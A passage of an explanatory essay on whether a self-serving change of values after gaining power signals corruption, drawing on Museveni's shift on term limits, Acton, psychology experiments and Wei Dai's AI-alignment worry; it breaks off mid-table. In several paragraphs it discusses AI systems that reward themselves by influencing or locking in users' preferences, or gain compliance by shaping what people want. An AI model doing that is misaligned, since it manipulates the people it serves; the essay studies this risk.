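# Self-serving value change as a sign of corruption by power

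## What the suspicion is and where it comes from

People who gain power sometimes change their values in ways that suit them. A politician who thought that nobody should rule for long may come to see long rule as a service to the country. Observers of politics have long suspected that power itself, rather than fresh insight, causes many such changes. The resulting rule of thumb is that a change in values that follows a gain in power and favours the person's own interests is a warning sign that power has corrupted them. The rule draws on political history, psychology and moral philosophy. It has also come to matter in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value, because an AI system may one day give the people it serves a great deal of power and then have to decide how to interpret their new opinions.

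### Yoweri Museveni, 1986 to 2026

Yoweri Museveni took the oath as president of Uganda on 29 January 1986, three days after his rebel army drove out the previous government, according to Mail & Guardian's *Under fire, Museveni marks 20 years in power* (2006). In his speech that day, which Daily Monitor's *Museveni 24 years later* reproduces, he called democratic government the people's right, not a favour from any regime. He told the crowd that Africa had often seen one group throw out another and then turn out worse, and asked them not to count his movement among those groups.

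His most famous remark from that year is that the problem of Africa, and of Uganda in particular, is not the people but "leaders who want to overstay in ...". Where he made it is less clear than most retellings suggest. Daily Monitor's *Ruling for long is good* places it in his 1986 victory speech, but the printed text of the swearing-in speech does not contain it. Capital FM's *He once criticised African leaders who cling to power* (2026), a reprint of a BBC profile, traces it to a collection of writing from 1986. Mayanja, in *Uganda's Autocratic Political System Is Failing Its People*, finds the same condemnation in two of his later books. He therefore expressed the view in print more than once, wherever he first voiced it.

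*What Has Sustained Museveni for Over Quarter a Century* (Mpagi, 2012) reports a former comrade's memory that, at a meeting just after the victory, Museveni rejected four years in power as too long and wanted two. At his swearing-in he promised elections within three years and a return to civilian rule. In 1989 the governing council gave him five more years, with one member objecting. The 1995 constitution then allowed a president two five-year terms. Museveni, already ten years in office, stood in 1996, saying he needed to test the new constitution. In his 2001 manifesto he stated six times that he was seeking "the last presidential term".

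In 2005 Parliament removed the presidential term limit, which would have kept Museveni off the ballot the following year. According to Kiyingi (2026), in an opinion piece in a Ugandan newspaper titled *The succession trap*, the government's side cited a long insurgency in the north, insecurity in the Teso region and the supposed lack of anyone else fit to lead. Several senior ministers objected, and one of them, Eriya Kategaya, urged Museveni to set a precedent of peaceful handover. By one participant's account, the dissenters lost their posts. Legislators received payments of five million shillings, officially to help them consult their constituents. In 2017 Parliament also repealed the requirement that presidential candidates be under 75, which let Museveni win a sixth term at 76, as the survey network Afrobarometer notes.

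His stated views also changed. The case for lifting the limit in 2005 rested on exceptional circumstances, which left the principle of term limits intact. In 2012 he told an audience in Kenya that "the more you stay, the more you learn". After his fifth election victory he told the BBC that "we don't believe in" presidential term limits. "Being president for a very long time is not a bad thing", he said in June 2017, as quoted in Africanews' *Uganda's Museveni says ruling for a short time bad for Africa* (2017). In January 2026, in an interview covered by SaharaReporters' *Ugandan Leader Museveni Defends About 40 Years In Office* (2026), he asked why Ugandans would not want to make use of him while he was neither dead nor senile. Oelofse's *Uganda's election ends with another term for Museveni* (2026) reports that the electoral commission declared him the winner of a seventh term later that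 month, with 71.65 percent of the vote. The term runs to 2031.

Museveni answers the charge of inconsistency by saying that he meant leaders who stay on without free elections. If so, his values never changed. But Human Rights Watch's *Uganda's President Museveni Declared Winner in Elections Amid Repression* (2026) describes security officers reportedly beating and arresting hundreds of people at opposition rallies before the January vote, which makes it hard to call that election free. His answer also fits poorly with the 2001 manifesto, in which he promised to give up an office that he was asking voters to grant him.

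### What the proposal claims

A value change here means a lasting change in what a person holds to be good, right or fair. Changes in tactics or factual beliefs do not count, though they can be hard to tell apart from changes in values. Museveni's switch from socialist barter schemes to market economics after he took office was mostly a change of mind about what works, and inflation fell from 300 percent in 1986 to about five percent twenty years later. His defence of long rule also relies on a factual claim, that experience makes better presidents. But someone who rejects term limits as such is also taking a position on who may rightfully rule and for how long, which is a question of value.

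Power means control over other people's options and outcomes, with limited accountability to them. A president who can dismiss ministers who object, and whose party can rewrite the constitution that constrains him, has more power than one who must leave office on a fixed date. A person's interests are their wealth, office, safety, standing and freedom from constraint.

Corruption here means a change in values caused by power and its rewards rather than by good reasons. It need not involve bribery or any other crime. If the payments to legislators in 2005 bought votes, they were corrupt in the everyday sense, but they would be little evidence of whether Museveni's own convictions had changed. A ruler who never steals or takes a bribe, and who sincerely believes that the country cannot do without him, may still be corrupt in this sense.

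Self-serving value change is a marker of corruption, as fever is of infection. Its presence or absence changes the probability of corruption, but it does not define corruption and cannot prove it. Doctors take fever seriously, although some feverish patients have no infection and some infected patients have no fever.

A false positive is a warning about a change that power did not corrupt. Museveni's supporters can reasonably argue that his change of mind is one. Uganda had changed presidents eight times in its first 25 years of independence, often violently. DW's *Uganda at a crossroads as Museveni begins new term* (2026) reports that under him the economy grew from $3.9 billion in 1986 to $53.9 billion in 2024, and that most Ugandans seem to credit him with political stability. Someone who lived through both periods might come to value continuity over rotation for good reasons. If that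 is what happened to Museveni, his reasons happened to match his interests. The evidence suggests that his rule brought benefits, but it does not establish that those benefits required him to stay or that they changed his mind.

The warning would also be false if he had wanted to stay from the start and said otherwise while it was useful. He would have been ambitious and deceitful, but his values would not have changed, so he would not have been corrupted in the special sense. An observer who had acted on the warning would still have little reason to regret it.

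When self-serving change is used as a marker of corruption, a false negative is corruption that shows no such change. Around 2000 Kizza Besigye, once Museveni's doctor and fellow fighter, argued to colleagues that the president was not about to hand over power. Others thought they could still persuade him to go. Museveni said publicly that he would serve one more term and leave, so anyone looking for a convenient shift in his professed values would have found none. If power had already changed what he really valued, the marker failed when a warning would have been most useful. Power may also make people crueller or more careless in ways that bring them no advantage, and the marker does not cover those changes.

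### Acton's presumption

The best-known sentence on the subject, "Power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely", comes from an 1887 letter from the English Catholic historian Lord Acton to Mandell Creighton, whose history of the papacy Acton thought too gentle on the popes. People usually quote the sentence alone, but the paragraph around it, which the economics website Econlib (2013) reprinted, is about how to weigh evidence. Creighton wanted to judge popes and kings with a presumption that they had done no wrong. Acton answered that any presumption should run "against the holders of power, increasing as the power increases", because the judgment of history has to make up for the legal responsibility that such people escape. He added that there was no worse heresy than the idea that "the office sanctifies the holder of it".

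Acton would therefore have an observer begin with suspicion and adjust it to how much power a person has. The proposal about self-serving change is narrower, because it bases suspicion on a particular kind of change in the powerful person and not on the office alone. The same letter also complicates the proposal. Acton thought great men were "almost always bad men", even when they had only influence and no authority, and that authority made them worse. If great men are usually bad even without authority, this suggests another explanation for much of what looks like corruption, namely that bad people rise and power gives them the chance to act as they always would have. Power has not corrupted a person whose values were self-serving from the beginning, because those values have not changed.

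### Wei Dai and the arrival of the idea in AI alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, wrote about the corrupting effect of power in blog posts in 2008. The version most directly relevant to AI came ten years later from Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money. Dai asked what might happen to people if machines had good goals, at a time when much of the field was worried about machines with bad ones.

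Dai started from a familiar weakness of machine-learning systems. An image classifier that does well on pictures like those it learned from can fail badly on unfamiliar ones, a problem researchers call distributional shift. It can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has tuned to fool it. Dai saw no reason to think human values were more robust. People form their values in a narrow range of circumstances, and he came to suspect that human judgment is sensible only in a small region of possible situations, surrounded by others in which people behave badly.

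An AI system that sincerely tried to help could take people out of that region. It could give them so much power so fast that their moral development could not keep up, and their values would no longer apply to their situation or would give answers little better than random. It could offer options that parts of human motivation cannot resist, as video games and social media already do on a smaller scale. In trying to find out what people most want, it could in effect be searching for inputs on which their values fail. When people asked for help with moral questions, it could produce extremely persuasive but wrong arguments.

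Deliberate reasoning can catch a mistaken gut feeling, but may miss it when both err in the same direction. Dai granted that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. Motivated reasoning often makes both err this way, because it steers toward a conclusion the reasoner wants while feeling like an honest search for the truth. A president may feel that staying in office is right and also find good arguments for staying, so he feels no confusion that would warn him.

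Researchers disagree about how much the problem matters. Dai thought the danger that well-motivated AI would corrupt human values was comparable to the danger from badly motivated AI. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, guessed that work on the problem would do about a tenth as much good as work on AI motives. Both estimates were rough intuitions, and Dai admitted that he did not know how to calculate such estimates.

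Dai's worry is also broader than the suspicion about self-serving change. Values that broke down at random would drift in every direction, often to their holder's disadvantage, and checking for self-serving change would not detect this. The suspicion applies to the part of his problem in which power shifts people's values to their own advantage.

That part alone is a problem for an AI system built to serve a principal, the person or group whose instructions or values it should act on. Suppose a head of government relies on such a system to draft laws and advise on security. In her first year she wants it to protect elections. In her sixth, after many successes, she sincerely tells it that elections have become a danger to the public and asks for help postponing them. If the system simply adopts her latest values, it will use its full abilities to advance any corruption that has taken place.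 If it keeps to the values of her first year, it will dismiss everything she has learned since, and obstruct her as firmly if she has grown wiser as if power has corrupted her. The system therefore needs some way to tell whether her values changed because she grew wiser or because power corrupted her.

Relying on her own preferences about how her values should develop does not remove the difficulty. Dai drew a comparison with mathematicians, who want their beliefs about mathematics to be true and do not merely have preferences about how those beliefs evolve. If moral questions also have right answers, which Dai thought nobody could yet rule out, she can be wrong about which changes improved her values, and a system that defers to her will repeat her mistake. If they have none, she will still be judging the change by the values it gave her.

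Three questions determine whether the marker can help such a system, a voter, or the powerful person herself. Does holding power change people's values, or does it mostly let them act on values they already had? Does a self-serving origin discredit a moral view? And how often has moral progress also benefited the people whose values changed?

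## What makes a change of values self-serving

All three questions assume that an observer can tell a self-serving change of values from other kinds. In ordinary speech, "self-serving" means that the change left the person better off. But people judge what is better by their values, and here those values have changed.

### The yardstick problem

Suppose a head of government sets out to protect elections and six years later wants to postpone one. By her original values, the change is a disaster because it turns her against what she meant to protect. By her present values, it is an improvement because she has stopped defending what she now sees as dangerous. We learn little about her from these judgments, since almost any change of values looks bad by the old values and good by the new ones. A new vegetarian thinks the change was for the better, and so does someone who has just gone back to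 eating meat.

Philosophers know this problem from studying major life choices. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, as his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had predicted, and was happy. Before the birth he did not want the preferences he would have as a father, but afterwards he approved of them. Ullmann-Margalit responded to the question of whether he chose rightly by asking who wants to know, and on whose behalf anyone could reply. *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (Oxford University Press, 2021) explains the difficulty by contrasting such decisions with planning the week's groceries. A shopper compares groceries using fairly settled preferences, whereas a big decision changes the preferences used to weigh the options.

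Picking one set of values gives odd results. In another Oxford University Press essay, someone who loves Disney World considers buying a year's pass that becomes valid only when they turn 80. Going by present values alone, they should pay a high price for something they will probably not want at 80. Relying on later values also causes problems. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a person who will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they stay single, so whichever life they choose will seem worse to them once they are living it.

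If someone's preferences rest on a factual mistake, a helper can ask what they would want if they knew better. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that when values change through drift, an act of will or a transforming experience, there is no sense in which the later preferences are better informed than the earlier ones. This is a practical problem for AI developers. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), common training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed, and can end up rewarding a system for influencing those preferences or locking them in. For example, a system scored by people's final preferences can raise its score by changing those preferences.

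### Interests as a third yardstick

To judge whether a change of values is self-serving, an observer needs a measure that depends on neither the old values nor the new ones. Wealth, office, safety, standing and freedom from constraint can serve as that measure because they help with nearly any aim. A politician who wants to abolish elections needs office and safety about as much as one who wants to defend them. The political philosopher John Rawls used a similar idea, which he called primary goods, to compare people's shares in a society without first ranking their goals. The list is not perfectly neutral, since a hermit has little use for standing, but an observer who applies it both before and after the change can at least make a consistent comparison.

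The condition is then a difference between two expected values:

D = E(interests if the person acts on the new values) − E(interests if the person acts on the old values)

E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by probability. The change has a self-serving direction if D is greater than zero. The person's situation and factual beliefs must be the same in both terms of the subtraction. Otherwise the benefits of gaining power would count as benefits of the new values, and everyone who changed their mind after a promotion would look self-serving.

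Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer scores the head of government's interests at 100 if she stays in office, 40 if she loses an election and retires safely, and 0 if an uprising removes her and she goes to prison. On her old values she would hold the election, which she has a 60 percent chance of winning, for an expected score of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76. On her new values she would postpone it, with an 85 percent chance of staying in office and a 15 percent chance of prison, for an expected score of 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 0 = 85. D is 85 − 76 = 9, so the change is self-serving. The table also gives invented scores for how good each action looks by her old and new values. The rows use different scales, so only the signs in the last column are comparable.

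| Yardstick | Hold the election | Postpone it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her old values | 90 | 20 | −70 |
| Her new values | 30 | 80 | +50 |
| Her interests | 76 | 85 | +9 |

The result depends on her circumstances as well as her new beliefs. If the chance of an uprising were 30 percent, postponing would score only 70, and D would be −6. D is zero when the chance is 24 percent. So the same change of mind could be self-serving if the army obeys her and self-sacrificing if it might not.

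The calculation uses what an informed observer could have expected at the time, because judging by outcomes would make tyrants who lost power look selfless. Even if the uprising comes and she goes to prison, her change of values was still self-serving when she made it.

The weights can matter too. If a safe retirement were worth 70 instead of 40, holding the election would score 88 and D would be −3. An observer should fix the weights before looking at the case. If reasonable weights give opposite signs, the observer should conclude that the direction is unclear. A large D that stays positive under any reasonable weights is much better evidence than a D of 9.

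### Direction, cause and motive

D measures only the direction of a change. The cause is whatever produced the change, and the motive is what the person consciously meant to achieve. People confuse the three when they say of a politician, "He only thinks that because it suits him." They are commenting on the direction of his change, but they also allege a bad cause and hint at a bad motive.

Critics of ideology have long argued about whether one can infer why people hold a belief from whom it benefits. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, describe the philosopher Raymond Geuss's distinction between functional criticism of a set of beliefs, which concerns the effects of accepting them, and genetic criticism, which concerns how they arose and spread. A functional critic of the view that long rule is good for a country would point to the rulers who benefit, while a genetic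 critic would have to show how those rulers came to hold it. Some theorists combine the two, arguing that ideologies exist because they support unjust social orders. Treating self-serving value change as a sign of corruption relies on a weaker claim, that when a change benefits the person, the benefit is more likely to have helped cause it.

The cause of a change in values also matters to designers of AI systems that learn from people's moral judgments. According to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), such a system should follow some shifts in those judgments and perhaps ignore others, and its designers cannot tell which to follow without understanding the mechanism behind each shift.

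People often do not know why their values changed, so their conscious motives are a poor guide to the cause. In an 1893 letter discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025), Friedrich Engels described thinkers who reason consciously and believe their conclusions follow from earlier ideas, when in his view the material conditions of their lives are shaping the result. A person can reason sincerely and be wrong about what is moving them, whether or not Engels's economics is right. The fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, does not plan to console himself. The foreword to *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster's study of irrational desires and beliefs, first published in 1983, describes the drive that changes the fox's mind as working "behind his back".

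Power can change a person's values even when the person's interests are not the cause. In a later chapter of the same book, *Belief, bias and ideology*, Elster distinguishes beliefs that come from a group's interest from those that come from its position, much as psychologists distinguish "hot" from "cold" causes of belief. A president who spends years being asked to settle quarrels may come to feel that people ought to have one firm authority over them. He may feel this because of what he sees every day, and would perhaps feel it even if he were tired of the job. Power has still shaped his values without giving him a good reason to change them, so this too is corruption in the sense used here.

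The direction of a change in values is evidence of its cause only if minds tend to err in that direction. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* with imaginary creatures who overestimate how much their self-benefiting actions harm others. They would need a rule telling them to do what benefits themselves even when it seems to harm the tribe. Among such creatures, a sudden enthusiasm for self-sacrifice would be suspicious. Whether to suspect self-serving change in humans therefore depends on evidence about human psychology, which the definition can't provide.

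### The counterfactual test

One way to get closer to the cause is to ask whether the same change would have come if it had been against the person's interests. In the head of government's case, the six years, the unrest, the advisers and the arguments would stay the same, but she would be certain to win the coming election, and the constitution would hand power to a caretaker whenever a vote was late. If she would still have come to see elections as a danger, her interests did not make the difference, but if she would have gone on praising them, her interests probably did.

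The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a related test for the beliefs of people under a government's rule. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, explains its central idea: if people believe a ruler's case for holding power only because that same power made them believe it, their agreement lends the ruler no support. The power of a state that indoctrinates its citizens is self-justifying in this way, so the state cannot cite their approval as independent support. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, frames the test as whether the ruled would still have accepted their rulers' legitimacy if they were not subject to force. A president's faith in his own rule would usually pass this test because nobody is forcing him to believe in it, so testing him requires reversing what he stands to gain.

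An observer can't rerun six years of history with the head of government's interests reversed, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. They can check whether any people who lived through the same unrest with opposite interests, such as opposition leaders or officials about to retire, came to the same view. They can also look at what the head of government thinks when a rival abroad postpones an election for similar reasons.

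Neither passing nor failing the test is conclusive. The president whose daily work persuaded him that people need one firm authority might pass, because his daily work would stay the same if his interests were reversed. A person can also fail even though their new view is well founded. A minister who never thought about disability until an accident put her in a wheelchair may conclude that public buildings should be accessible to everyone. She would not have changed her mind without the accident, and she now has an interest in ramps. But that interest helped change her mind by drawing her attention to reasons that had been good all along, and those reasons persuaded her.

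### Gains that are easy to miss

A ruler might eat plain food, own two coats and take over another institution every year, having come to believe that divided authority is immoral. This change of values rightly counts as self-serving because office and freedom from constraint are on the list of interests, even though an observer who looked for palaces and foreign bank accounts would find none. Power is useful for austere purposes as well as luxurious ones, and a man who cares nothing for money can still be corrupted by the pleasure of being obeyed. However, if he closes every peaceful route to replacing him, he may make a violent one more likely, so an observer who gives great weight to his safety could find that D is negative.

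A conversion that requires great sacrifice can still bring a hidden benefit, such as status. For example, a property developer might give most of her fortune to the homeless, declare that nobody should own a second house, and become one of the most admired people in the country. People often display their morals partly for status, and may not know they are doing so. Ullmann-Margalit quotes the psychologist William James, who listed ambition and cupidity, or greed, among the passions that can set off a conversion. The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks. Buchanan and Levinson note that the first people to challenge an accepted injustice tend to be privileged, and can find new allies without unacceptable losses if their old circle shuts them out.

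Whether the developer's change counts as self-serving depends on how much the admiration is worth to her and whether she could have expected it. If she spoke up when most people she knew would despise her for it, D was probably negative, even if she was honoured later. D may have been positive, despite what she gave up, if people were already being praised for speaking up. This seems right in principle, but observers will often misjudge D because reputation is harder to measure than money.

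Standing has to mean the regard of other people. If feeling like a good person also counted, nearly every sincere moral change would be self-serving, and the marker would not help identify corruption. In *Ideology and dystopia*, Elster and Landemore (2008) reject a similar move in political science. The economist Bryan Caplan had suggested that people who vote for the public good do so, in effect, to gain a good self-image, and Elster and Landemore call that explanation incoherent.

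### Changes in people without power

An enslaved person concludes that slavery is wrong. If there is a real prospect of emancipation, acting on the conclusion serves her safety and freedom, and D is positive. If she can act on it only by attempting an escape that will probably end in her death, D may be negative. The definition gives the correct direction in both situations, but treating the positive result as a sign of corruption would be a serious mistake, because she has gained no power that could have corrupted her. This is why the marker applies only to a self-serving change that follows a gain in power.

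The counterfactual test would not clear her of the charge of being self-serving. Had she been born a slaveholder, with much to lose from abolition, she might well never have reached the conclusion. But her position also taught her what slavery does to people, which is a good reason for condemning it. The test cannot separate her interests from her experience, because it is hard to imagine reversing the first without changing the second. Self-interest also explains such views less easily than it may seem to. Rosen's *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology* begins from the puzzling fact that people who suffer oppression, exploitation or even slavery do not always reject their treatment.

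Some people under a master come to want what the master wants them to want. Elster's chapter *Sour grapes* calls the general process adaptive preference formation, in which people adjust their aspirations to their possibilities. He raised it as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one that best satisfies people's wants or makes them happiest. Suppose a fox thinks some grapes are sour only because he could not have them. A utilitarian who goes by the fox's wants will see no loss in keeping the grapes from him. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster thought people adapt unconsciously, in response to the discomfort of wanting what they cannot get. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, applied the idea to women, whose wants may have adapted to the limited choices open to them.

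Suppose a servant who once resented his master now believes that obedience is the highest virtue. If resentment would have brought him only beatings, his new values make him safer, and D is positive. If it would have led him to leave for a better job, D is negative. The marker is absent in either case because he has no power. That is correct as a judgment of whether power has corrupted him, but it is a poor guide for anyone who wants to help him, because his master's power may well have produced his values. An observer can find this out by calculating D again with the master's interests instead of the servant's, and by asking Williams's question about force. An AI system that has influence over the people it serves needs the same check. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a standard of satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one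 that gains their compliance by shaping what they want.

Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many of the preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Someone who will never play professional football does well to stop longing for it. Bruckner defines an adaptive preference as one that responds to the options a person has. The definition doesn't require those options to be few, so a president who discovers that he can stay for life, and then comes to value staying, has adapted too. If Bruckner is right, the adaptation alone does not make the president's new value irrational. But his new preference may take from other people the chance to replace him, whereas a servant who accepts his position gives up something of his own.

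### Changes on behalf of others

A judge rises to the highest court and comes to believe that her ethnic group deserves most of the senior posts in the state. She already has the best post she could hope for and gains almost nothing herself, so D is close to zero and the change does not count as self-serving. D would be clearly positive for a party leader who came to the same belief and whose office depends on the group's votes. The judge's result is correct about her own interests but misses a real bias. Aytac reports findings from social psychology that people favour their own group even when the groups have no conflict of interest, and that sorting people into minimal categories is enough to produce the effect. He adds that group loyalty also distorts how members form beliefs.

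It is better to keep D for the person's own interests and to calculate a separate figure for a group that the observer has named in advance. Everyone belongs to many groups, such as those based on family, region, profession, religion or age, and almost any change of values would help one of them. Almost any change would therefore count as self-serving if the definition included the interests of every group the person belongs to.

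The hardest and most familiar case for the definition may be a ruler who has always cared about the poor and comes to believe that only the ruler's own rule protects them. Acting on this belief keeps the ruler in office, so the change is plainly self-serving, but it is a change in a factual belief and not in the ruler's values. The definition covers only changes of value, so it does not flag this case. That is the right result if the belief is true and rests on good evidence, but badly wrong if the ruler holds the belief because it is convenient. Any ruler could then escape suspicion by describing a new ambition as a factual discovery.

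Correcting a ruler's belief that only they can protect the poor can show whether their values have changed. Suppose independent evidence shows that a likely successor would protect the poor just as well. A ruler whose values are unchanged should now be willing to leave, but one who accepts the evidence and still wants to stay has come to value their own rule for its own sake. If the ruler keeps rejecting such evidence, an observer should be as suspicious of the belief as of a change of values.

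## What holding power does to people

Most writers on the subject think power tends to change people in self-serving ways, but they disagree about how. Some of the mechanisms they propose would change what a person values, while others would only make the person bolder in pursuing what they already valued.

### Leaders who become the organisation

The sociologist Robert Michels gave one of the first detailed accounts of what holding power does to people in his book *Political Parties* (1911). He studied European socialist parties, especially the German Social Democrats, a party he had belonged to. Michels wanted to know why a few officials ran these parties even though they existed to give workers a voice. He thought the cause was partly practical, because a large party needs people who can negotiate, write and keep accounts, and ordinary members come to depend on them.

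A worker who takes a paid party post cannot easily go back to the factory, so his livelihood depends on the party and his place in it. In time he stops distinguishing the party's interests from his own and hears criticism of his leadership as an attack on the cause. Michels summed up this attitude by applying to party leaders an adapted version of the remark attributed to Louis XIV, "I am the state".

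In Michels's account, an official who once valued his office for what it did for the workers comes to value keeping it. This would be a real, self-serving change of values, and it could happen without his lying to anyone. But Michels relied on parties he knew and on historical examples. He did not compare officials with similar members who never took office, so he could not show that holding office, rather than age or experience, had changed them.

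### Supervisors who look down on their workers

The American psychologist David Kipnis studied the effects of holding power in a 1972 laboratory experiment. According to *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013), 28 business students acted as supervisors in a simulated workplace. Half could raise or cut pay and transfer workers, while the others could only persuade. Supervisors with these powers tried to influence their workers 198 times and relied on persuasion in only 32 attempts (16 percent).

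That result is unsurprising, since people with several ways to influence others will use more than one. The student supervisors who had power also rated their workers lower afterwards than those without power did, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the lower the rating. Thirty-five percent of the supervisors with power wanted to meet the worker for a coffee or a coke, compared with 79 percent of those without it. Supervisors without power were also almost three times as likely to attribute a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation.

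Kipnis thought each of these results led to the next. A supervisor who offers a raise and then sees good work credits the raise rather than the worker, and so has less reason to respect the worker or seek their company. In 1976 Kipnis and three colleagues reported a similar pattern among housewives who employed maids and among married couples. People who used stronger means of control were more likely to think they controlled the other person, and thought less of that person. This was a survey, so the low opinion may have come first and led to the stronger methods.

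A president who believes that ministers agree with him only because he can dismiss them may likewise conclude that their judgment is worth little. He could then easily come to think that nobody else is fit to govern. Kipnis did not test for that second conclusion, though, and his sample of 28 students was very small. MacLellan found no published replication in the four decades that followed and ran a small pilot of his own, in which supervisors hardly used their powers and rated their workers much the same whether or not they had those powers. The pilot did not confirm Kipnis's result, but it covered only 28 attempts at influence, too few to overturn it. MacLellan also describes a 2001 experiment by Overbeck and Park that points the other way. People playing professors remembered more of an email exchange than people playing students, perhaps because they felt more responsible for it.

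### More reward, less restraint

In 2003 the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed that power strengthens a person's tendency to approach rewards and weakens the tendency to hold back. This became the leading theory in the field. They reasoned that powerful people have more resources and fewer people who can punish them, so they encounter more opportunities, while people without power face more threats. They predicted that the powerful would notice rewards, think quickly and automatically, feel good and act freely, while the powerless would watch for danger, deliberate, feel worse and restrain themselves.

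Tyler Sabey, a management researcher, led the first meta-analysis of this theory. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combines 1,712 effect sizes from 813 independent samples, with 269,534 participants. Sabey's team found good support for the theory. Power was more strongly linked to approaching rewards than to reduced caution, and it affected behaviour mostly through emotion. *Why power makes people bolder*, an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business at Sabey's university, lists helping others and speaking up among the behaviours that power increases, alongside aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment.

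Broad evidence links power with boldness. Boldness is not a change of values, but the theory suggests how such a change might follow. If holding office feels good, officeholders have a motive to see it as justified, and motivated reasoning could lead them to that view. Sabey's team did not measure whether this happens.

### Sincere reformers

Yudkowsky offered an evolutionary explanation in 2008. Suppose that among our ancestors, men left more descendants if they won power and used it to take more wives and feed their own children better. A man who announced this plan would have attracted few supporters, and one who hid it might have given himself away, because people are imperfect liars. Natural selection could then have favoured men who honestly believed that the current chief was corrupt and that the tribe needed new leadership, and who enjoyed power once they had it. Such a reformer has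 no secret plan to exploit his position, but when he later takes more than his share, he will feel that he deserves it.

If Yudkowsky is right, a leader's sincerity before taking power is weak evidence of what the leader will want afterwards. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he argued that people should refuse to cheat their way to power even when it seems best for the tribe, because evolution has distorted that judgment. He expected a well-designed AI system to lack the tendency to be corrupted by power, since he saw it as a biological adaptation with no reason to appear in software. He wrote that long before developers began training AI systems on huge amounts of human writing, which gives such systems another way to acquire human habits of thought.

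The hypothesis fits stories like Museveni's, but Yudkowsky had little evidence for it beyond that fit and his own experience. He once drafted a one-sided account of a reporter who had treated him unfairly, and felt a surge of pleasure at the thought that nobody could answer back. The feeling passed after he resisted it for a few minutes, and he concluded that people can beat the temptation. He also admitted that the hypothesis faces a serious difficulty. Hunter-gatherer bands tend to stop any one man from rising far above the rest, so our ancestors may have had few chances to abuse great power. Some readers added that Stalin and Hitler do not fit the hypothesis well, since they used their power to gain more of it and to persecute enemies, and showed little sign of the personal indulgence that evolution should have favoured.

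### Whether power makes people behave worse

Zhang and Wei (2023) pooled 132 samples from 95 articles to compare power with status, meaning the respect a person gets from others. Power was associated with more unethical behaviour and status with less. A plausible reason is that people have to behave well to keep others' respect, whereas someone with enough power can get what they want without it. Both effects were partly explained by how people thought about moral questions, which makes this study more relevant to values than most research on power. But many of the underlying studies measured power and conduct at the same time, so the link between them may exist because unscrupulous people were better at getting power.

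The link also seems to depend on culture, though researchers have not settled how. Zhang and Wei found that power's indirect effect on unethical behaviour was stronger where people more readily accept unequal power. Across four studies (447 participants) and a meta-analysis, Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) found that holding power predicted more corrupt attitudes and acts, such as taking bribes, among people with an individualist outlook and fewer among those with a collectivist one. Researchers usually describe China as both collectivist and accepting of unequal power, so the two findings suggest different effects of power there.

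If power made people generally more selfish, it should make them less helpful. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 effect sizes from 14,871 people whom experimenters had made to feel temporarily powerful or powerless. They found no significant overall effect on helping, giving or cooperating. But feeling powerful raised helping by 0.75 standard deviations when other people could see the helpful act. When nobody could see it, feeling powerful lowered helping by an estimated 0.37 standard deviations, with a margin of error that just included zero. People who felt powerful also responded well to appeals that stressed the benefit to the helper, but not to appeals to altruism.

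On these figures, power makes people help when helping benefits them, which is close to what one would expect if power changed people's values in self-serving ways. But the figures are less reliable than they look. Only ten effect sizes come from clearly visible acts, and four of those seem to come from just two experiments, which Zhu and colleagues list once from an unpublished work and once from an article, with identical group sizes and proportions of women. More than a dozen rows in their list of studies also pair a negative effect with a margin of error that lies wholly or mostly above zero, so some of the signs must be wrong. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) concerns helpful acts that bring the helper no status, and the conclusion in its title is hard to reconcile with the idea that powerful people help mainly for show.

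### Five experiments on hypocrisy

*Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Adam Galinsky, 2010) reports the best-known experiments on power and moral judgment. They are also the closest laboratory parallel to self-serving value change, because they tested whether power changes what people consider acceptable for themselves.

In the first experiment, 61 Dutch students wrote about a time when they had power or a time when they lacked it. Half of them then judged how acceptable it is to claim too much for travel expenses. The other half rolled dice in private to decide how many lottery tickets they would get, and reported the result. If everyone reported honestly, the average would be about 50 tickets. Students who had recalled having power condemned the false expense claims somewhat more strongly, but also reported winning more tickets. Different students did the judging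 and the rolling, so the experiment did not test whether the same person would condemn cheating and also cheat.

The next three experiments, with 172 students, measured the double standard directly. Some students played a prime minister or a civil servant, some recalled an experience of power, and some solved a word puzzle containing words about power. Each then rated a minor offence on a nine-point scale, where nine meant fully acceptable. Half rated it as their own act and half as someone else's. The fifth experiment, with 105 students, used the same offence as the fourth but asked students to recall a time when they had or lacked power, either deservedly or undeservedly. The table gives the average ratings.

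| Experiment and offence | Power | Own act | Another's act | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: speeding when late | High | 7.63 | 6.33 | +1.30 |
| 2: speeding when late | Low | 7.23 | 7.33 | −0.10 |
| 3: not declaring extra wages | High | 7.57 | 6.63 | +0.94 |
| 3: not declaring extra wages | Low | 6.84 | 7.70 | −0.86 |
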